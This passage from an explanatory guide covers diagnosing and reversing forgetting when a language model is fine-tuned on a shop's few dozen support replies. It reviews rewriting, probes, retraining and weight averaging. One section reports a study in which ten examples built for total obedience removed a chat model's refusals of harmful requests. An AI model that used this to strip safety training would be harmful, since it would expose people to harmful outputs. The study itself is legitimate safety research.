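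Joshi and colleagues dispute that on-policy data is the cause of better retention, because ordinary fine-tuning performs comparably to SDFT when both methods are tuned for retention as well as new-task performance. Shenfeld and colleagues had chosen each method's settings by new-task performance alone. *RL's Razor* more fairly compared the best trade-offs across many settings, but its lowest learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning of language models was 1e-5. Lin and colleagues saw severe damage to a model of the same family and size at half that rate. *RL's Razor* may therefore have missed the lower learning rates at which ordinary fine-tuning does best.

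Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate on answers the starting model had written. This reduced forgetting, but the models didn't reach the same new-task score, even with ten epochs instead of two. Joshi and colleagues' results show that this shortfall doesn't always occur.

On-policy data seems to be one way to keep the change small, but retention doesn't seem to require it. The experiment with precomputed labels supports this, because training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. On-policy training may be less sensitive to a poorly chosen learning rate. However, in a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from what the model could already do.

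### Rewriting the shop's 48 replies

With a few dozen examples, the simplest approach is to have the starting model rewrite the answers before an ordinary training run. The shop gives the model a customer's message and the staff's reply, and asks it to reword the reply while keeping every fact. The model writes four drafts per message, 192 in all. Staff discard any draft that gets the policy wrong. For each message, they can then pick the remaining draft on which the model has the lowest average loss when given only the customer's message.

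The staff's reply has to be in the prompt because the assistant can't produce the 45-day rule from its own knowledge. Similarly, in the mathematics experiment with DFT, training on the model's own answers raised the new-task score only from 18.4% to 25.0%, though it left the score on the six other tests at 57%. On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues found that ordinary training on the teacher's answers beat training on the original ones but fell short of SDFT. That dataset had about 4,000 examples, so expecting a benefit from 48 is an extrapolation.

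Checking the rewrites matters more in a small dataset. If 5% of them contained an error, two or three of the 48 would teach the wrong policy, and the model would train on each of those three times. Staff should compare every period, amount and exception with the written policy, and check that the rewrite hasn't dropped any exceptions. For example, "Refunds within 45 days" is wrong if sale items don't qualify.

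Rewriting can also remove the tone the shop wants to teach. When staff check the replies for words below Sun and colleagues' threshold, they could keep the deliberate ones, such as "Hiya", and let the model replace the accidental ones, such as one employee's odd abbreviations.

If the model still forgets too much, the shop can have it rewrite the replies after each epoch of six steps, but the new replies would need checking each time. SDFT avoids the checking and would need only 144 student replies for three epochs. If the teacher's weights are updated by 2% per step, they would still consist of about 70% starting weights after 18 steps, so the teacher would change little during the run. But SDFT needs special training code and a model good enough to teach itself. RL would require staff to score several replies per message. With five replies per message, they would score 720 over three epochs.

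The shop should also train a model on the staff's original replies, with a separate search for the learning rate, and compare the two models on new refund questions and on earlier abilities. If training on the original replies at a low learning rate keeps French and arithmetic within the forgetting budget, those replies are the better choice because they contain the tone and policy the shop set out to teach.

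## Telling lost abilities from hidden ones, and recovering them

Suppose the shop's assistant answered 80% of arithmetic test questions correctly before fine-tuning and answers 50% of them correctly now. The training may have destroyed some of its arithmetic ability, or the model may still be able to add but treat the question as a complaint and reply with an apology. Customers don't get the right answer in either case, but in the second the ability is only hidden, and a different prompt or a small repair may bring it back.

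### Answering the wrong task

Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, which argued that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit guess about which task a prompt calls for, instead of erasing its capabilities. A simplified formula separates the two:

P(correct) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(correct | task, prompt)

Suppose the starting model treats a sum as arithmetic 98% of the time, and gets 82% of those sums right, so it scores 80% overall. If fine-tuning lowers the 98% to 61%, and the model writes a refund reply to the remaining sums, its score falls to 50% even though it is as good at arithmetic as before. A prompt that makes the task obvious should then restore most of the lost points.

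*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that a model's alignment with a task is often only a few tokens deep. If so, the shop could write the first words of the answer, such as "The total is", and let the model continue. This is an extrapolation from the paper's argument, but it takes only minutes to try.

### Changing the prompt or the question

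The systematic test that takes the least work is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. The shop should give the same prompt to the starting model, because examples may help that model too. If the starting model then scores 84% and the tuned one 82%, nearly all of the 30-point drop was a failure to use an ability the tuned model still has. Worked examples had this effect on the code-trained models that answered questions with program code.

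A score that recovers when examples are added to the prompt shows what the model can do with that help, so it doesn't predict what customers will get without it. The examples may also teach the model a simple task rather than uncover an ability it already had. If the score stays low, the ability may be gone, or the examples may not have been clear enough to bring it out.

Next, the shop can turn the questions into multiple-choice ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show how much this can reveal. They trained a small transformer on facts about 4,000 invented people, such as their employers and birthplaces. For half of the people, the answers came from the first half of the possible values, and for the rest, they came from the second half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

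At the worst point, the model recalled only 12% of the old facts whose answers were in the first half. But for 86% of all these facts, it still ranked the correct answer above every other answer in that half. Each half held roughly 60 to 110 values, so a random guess would have been right about 1% of the time. Recall usually failed because the model ranked an answer of the new kind above the correct old one.

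On an ordinary four-option test, the shop would need to correct for guessing. Even then, a good score can't show that the assistant still writes French, because fine-tuning often harms free-form answers more than multiple-choice ones.

### Reading the information from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that is trained to predict something from the numbers a layer produces. The developer trains only the probe and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

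In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) probed small transformers that had learned to count letters in a string. In one setting, they pretrained the models to count almost always the letter "a", then fine-tuned them to count "b"s in strings with exactly one more "b" than "a". A model could solve this by counting the "a"s as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper.

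The fine-tuned models did badly when asked to count "a"s, but a probe could still read the number of "a"s from their intermediate layers. When the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons made the models better at counting "a"s and worse at counting "b"s. The old ability survived less well at a tenth of the pretraining rate, where probes found a loss in models that had seldom counted "b"s in pretraining.

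A probe can show that a layer contains information without showing that the rest of the model uses it. The probe may also learn to work out the answer itself from the layer's output, so its results need a comparison. Jain and colleagues probed story-writing models for plot twists and, for comparison, a model pretrained on stories without any. For the shop, a probe could show that a layer still encodes which language a message is in, but not that the model can reply in that language.

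### Retraining briefly

The most demanding test is to retrain the model on a little of the old task and see how quickly the ability returns. Hetherington and Seidenberg used this test on the arithmetic network in 1989, and it remains the most direct test for a skill.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their story-writing models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. They compared these models with one that had no earlier training on twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for that model and a fine-tuned model that started at the same level.

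| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The first model had kept something that helped it relearn, although this didn't show in its stories at the start. The advantage had gone by 3,000 steps, so comparing the models only at the end of a long retraining run would not have shown it. Without the second model, which reached 31% with nothing to recover, one might have mistaken the first model's whole rise from 12% to 56% for recovered ability.

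Facts allow a simpler design, because learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained the model on questions about half of the old facts and tested it on the other half. Even after all the training on new people, it got 96% right. They call this kind of drop spurious forgetting, because the model had kept the facts but no longer applied them to the questions.

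They also ran a much smaller experiment, closer in size to the shop's. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. They then trained it for ten more epochs on ten harmful requests, each paired with a refusal written by the original model, and the rate rose to about 99%.

The collapse shows that ten examples can be enough to switch off a trained behaviour, though these were chosen for that purpose, unlike the shop's replies. The recovery is weaker evidence that the old safety training had survived, because refusing is easy to learn and a model that refused every request would also score close to 100%. A comparison with a model that never had safety training would help settle this.

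The shop has no copy of its assistant that never learned French to compare against, but it could retrain the tuned model on ten French answers about travel, then test the model's French on cooking and contracts. Ten answers about travel can't teach the vocabulary for those subjects, so a good score would mean that most of the French was still there.

### When forgetting reverses itself

In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the model regained part of its lost recall while still training on new facts alone. Their explanation starts from a change that all the new facts have in common. Suppose the model's scores for an old question are 5 for "Oslo", which is correct, 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "Leeds". If training adds 4 to every answer of the new kind, including "Leeds", then "Leeds" rises to 6 and becomes the top answer. "Oslo" still scores higher than "Rome", so the old knowledge is intact but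 hidden.

Transformers rescale their internal vectors to a fixed magnitude, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that identifies each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so training reduces it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause a slower, lasting loss.

The same researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on facts about invented people at a learning rate of 1e-5. Its recall of 422 real facts fell from 87% to 28% after 80 steps, then rose to 38% by step 400. They then removed the strongest single component of the change in each weight matrix. This raised recall to 77% at step 80 and 70% at step 400, whereas removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

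The repair lowered recall of the new facts at step 400 from 90% to 40%, but it did more than undo the training. In a separate run on little-known real products, the repaired model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones. The unrepaired model had recalled 72% of the old facts at the point in training when it recalled the same share of new ones.

Recall of the old facts never recovered on its own in the run on real products. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type helps predict its maker, so the common shift stays useful for the new facts. The two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

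These results give the shop no reason to keep training in the hope that the model's French will return. The shop's replies share a tone and a subject, so the common shift might stay useful, as it did for the products. In the small transformers, the collapse was deeper at higher learning rates and shallower with fewer new facts, which favours a short run at a low learning rate on the 48 replies. In OLMo, recall of old facts rose during the first 25 to 30 steps, but the learning rate was still warming up then, so this is weak evidence about the shop's 18 steps.

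### Averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights

A developer who has kept the starting weights can also move the tuned model part of the way back:

averaged w = (1 − α) × starting w + α × tuned w

An α of 0 gives the starting model, and an α of 1 gives the tuned one. If tuning moved a weight from 0.0200 to 0.0202, an α of 0.5 sets it to 0.0201. The method needs no training and produces a single model of the usual size.

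*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method as WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a standard photo collection raised its accuracy on those photos from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five harder variants, including sketches, from 73.4% to 68.6%. With α at 0.5, which weights the two models equally, the averaged model scored 86.8% and 76.9%, better than either model alone. Choosing the best α separately for each figure added only 0.3 and 0.5 points.

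Averaging the starting and tuned weights equally can keep most of the gain from tuning while avoiding most of the damage. Suppose the old loss is lowest at the starting weights, the new loss is lowest at the tuned weights, and each rises with the square of the distance from its minimum. A model that is a fraction α of the way from the starting weights to the tuned weights then has α² of the damage and 1 − (1 − α)² of the gain. At α = 0.5, it has a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the gain.

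Real losses only roughly follow this pattern. *MemSFT* (2026) reports a sweep on Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned with LoRA on biology instructions. Scaling LoRA's correction by α has the same effect as averaging the weights. Scores are out of 100.

| α | Biology | Average of five general tests | Worst-affected general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 83.2 | 85.8 |
| 0.4 | 19.1 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| 0.6 | 27.4 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
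| 0.8 | 31.2 | 78.0 | 63.8 |

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 added 3.8 points in biology and cost 18.9 on one general test.

Sometimes averaging recovers only part of the loss. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small image classifier, and its accuracy on its original images fell from 69.8% to 19.6%. Averaging brought that accuracy back to 54.2% but lowered accuracy on the new images by 8.8 points.

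*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses averaging between the starting and tuned models to test whether damage is reversible. In a single run on bird photographs, an α of 0.5 raised one held-out score from 71.6 to 82.3 without lowering the matching score on the new task. This shows that a good compromise exists, but the tuned model may still have lost the ability, because averaging puts back part of the starting model.

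### Where averaging failed

Harmon and colleagues took three fine-tuned language models, each with 7 billion weights, and averaged each model's weights with those of the model it had started from. Mixing in even a small share of the starting weights made Qwen2.5-Coder perform worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. OpenThinker improved slightly overall, but with moderate forgetting. The researchers concluded that merging, the general name for combining models' weights, did not reliably reduce forgetting.

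Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons. They combined only two sets of weights, whereas earlier studies often combined eight or more, and their models' weights may have moved unusually far apart. Averaging works when the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues note that the loss doesn't stay low between two networks trained from different random weights, whose average is no better than a random classifier. After a long training run, the line may likewise cross a region where neither the old nor the new ability works, but Harmon and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

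Prashant and colleagues got a worse result when they trained on only about 3,600 questions and answers about invented authors. With averaging at α = 0.5, Qwen3-4B lost 15.7 points on old tests, compared with 9.6 after ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama-3-8B lost 20.2, compared with 9.0. Instruction following fell most, by 38 and 50 points. The researchers chose each method's settings by new-task accuracy, which may have favoured high learning rates for averaging, because a model must change a lot to still know the new facts after half the change is removed.

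Zheng and colleagues tried a related repair on their model trained on facts about invented people. They subtracted a scaled copy of the weight change that occurred early in training. Accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to 23% with almost no loss on the new ones, and to 31% with a loss of about 4 points on the new ones. Brief retraining had shown that the model still held nearly all the old facts, so simple arithmetic on the weights can fail to recover a hidden ability.

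### Averaging after a short run

The shop's weights would probably move by only one or two tenths of a percent, far less than in a long training run. Over such a short distance, the model's outputs should change almost in proportion to α, and the line between the old and new weights is less likely to pass through a region where the model performs badly. But an α of 0.5 would then have much the same effect as halving the learning rate, and it may also halve what the model has learned about refunds. None of these averaging experiments used a few dozen examples, so the shop has to test averaging on its own model.

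A developer can try α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 without further training, but should choose between them on one set of questions and measure the result on another. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* swept α on OPT-1.3b using the evaluation sets themselves, so its curves compare methods but don't show which value to deploy. Differences between α values may also mean little when fine-tuning has barely changed a model. In *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), the average score was 41.37% after fine-tuning, 41.50% at an α of 0.875 and 41.33% at 0.75, and the paper calls the difference too small to establish a general benefit.

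The shop should compute the average in 32-bit numbers, because rounding to bfloat16 could erase or double half of a very small weight change.

### When to discard the run

The tests should use the prompts that customers will type. If a line in the assistant's standing instructions restores the spreadsheet formulas, and the remaining loss on new questions is within the forgetting budget, the shop can keep the model. It shouldn't rely on such a line for refusals, because a customer's message can counteract it.

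The shop should discard the run if an important ability is still outside the budget after it has tried changing the instructions and all three averages. It should also discard the run if the only average within the budget answers refund questions no better than the starting model. Retraining the damaged model on French would be another fine-tuning run, with its own side effects on arithmetic or refusals. Starting again from the saved original takes 18 steps.

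The diagnosis can guide the new run. If worked examples restored the old scores, it makes sense to replay the starting model's ordinary answers in training. If neither prompts nor brief retraining helped, the shop should first try a lower learning rate.

Another option is to train fewer of the weights, such as only the attention weights. In their ten-example experiment, Zheng and colleagues froze the lowest six layers, which cut the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 99.8% to 1.2%. Freezing these layers may limit what the model can learn, so the shop would have to check the refund replies again.
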